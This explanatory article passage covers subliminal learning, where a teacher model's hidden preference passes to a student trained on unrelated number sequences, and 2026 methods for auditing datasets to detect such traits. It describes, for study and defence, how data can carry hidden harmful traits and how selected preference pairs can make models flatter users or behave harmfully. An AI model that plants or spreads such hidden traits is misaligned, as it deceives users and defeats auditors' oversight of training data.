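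In another experiment, each training example showed the result of one coin flip. The model learned to state how often the coin landed heads, although this required averaging over more than 100 examples. This is much like learning a bank's approval rate from individual decisions. The results were unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task on which the researchers compared them.

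Deleting every document that names Paris would not have removed the fact, because none did. But a person could have found such facts from a good summary of the data. Someone with a map and a table of the distances could locate the city, and someone who counted the coin flips would see the bias.

By 2025, researchers had found that models can sometimes describe a behaviour they learned only from examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses a similar effect to search datasets for patterns that people cannot see.

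### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered such patterns in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on these sequences. The sequences contain no references to cats, but when asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

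Hu and colleagues followed the same design with Qwen2.5-7B, a freely available model, and four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls). For each animal they generated 10,000 examples and removed those in the wrong format. When instructed to love an animal, the model named it in 98 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent without any instruction. In other experiments, models have passed on more worrying traits in this way, including harmful behaviour and attitudes to political figures.

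The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student start from the same base model. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its answers about numbers depend on u + v, its answers about animals depend on v alone, and both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. To make the teacher favor owls in its answers, someone raises v to 1, which also changes its answers about numbers from 0 to 1. The student then trains only on the teacher's answers about numbers. Each training step raises u and v equally, until both reach 0.5 and their sum is 1. Because the student's answers about animals depend on v, they have also moved halfway to the teacher's.

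Someone who reads the teacher's numbers sees only the 1 and cannot tell which weight produced it. If another model used u and a third weight for numbers, and v only for animals, the same training would not change its answers about animals. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which is explained in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). If the teacher and student share a base model, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem does not guarantee that the change will be large enough to notice.

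The effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in Qwen2.5-7B and a small Gemma model, but some models show no sign of it under the usual training. It can also disappear if the student gets different general instructions in training and in testing. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. But Hu and colleagues also produced it by training only the table that converts words into numbers, even in models that had seemed immune. The trait can also pass between models with different bases if the teacher's responses cover a wide range of topics.

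### Looking for the trait in the data

Several attempts to find the trait in the numbers have failed. Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt, but the model could not identify the animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared the base model's average internal activity on 512 examples from a teacher with a hidden preference to its average on 512 ordinary number sequences, and found no sign of the animal. In some datasets, the changes that training would make to the weights did point towards the trait, but the researchers could recognise this only because they already knew which direction to look for.

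Filtering single documents can still remove slurs, private details, openly harmful instructions and statements of facts the model should not learn. It can also help against a hidden trait, but only if the auditor knows which trait to filter for. Egan and colleagues describe earlier work that traced the effect to a small share of the words or numbers in the teacher's output, and prevented it by excluding these from training.

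Two methods from 2026 search whole datasets for an unknown trait. The one by Hu and colleagues looks for the instruction that best explains the data. If the teacher was instructed to love cats, the base model should predict the teacher's numbers better when given the same instruction. The gain on each example is tiny, but it adds up over thousands. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the program first finds the list of numbers that works best in place of an instruction. It then has the model put this list into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that most help the model predict the data.

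In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. When given these texts as instructions, the model named the animal in 88 per cent of its answers on average. Seven established methods of searching for instructions were each run 20 times, and none ever found the animal. Some of them improved the predictions, but the instructions they produced were gibberish.

Hu and colleagues also selected pairs from an existing collection of preference data, without altering any of them, so that a model trained on the selection would flatter users or behave harmfully. The trait came entirely from the choice of records. It also passed to models other than the one used for the selection, and the search could still produce a description of it.

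Egan and colleagues need several datasets from the same teacher, such as one of numbers and others from different tasks. They train a copy of the base model on each dataset and record how its weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the changes from learning each task's skills should vary. For each direction of change, the method in effect divides the average change by its variance.

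Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in four datasets, and a skill moves them in another direction by 1, 5, 5 and 9. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. But its variance is 8 and the trait's is 0.005, so dividing the average by the variance gives 0.6 for the skill and 200 for the trait. The researchers then exaggerate the change in the direction with the highest ratio and read what the model writes. In their experiments with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in replies about other subjects. Removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability.

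The calculation always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. A harmless habit in all the teacher's output, such as a way of formatting answers, could stand out just as clearly as a hidden trait. Better predictions do not prove that a trait exists, as the gibberish instructions show. An auditor should therefore run the same search on data from a model without the suspected trait, to see how often the search finds a trait that is not there.
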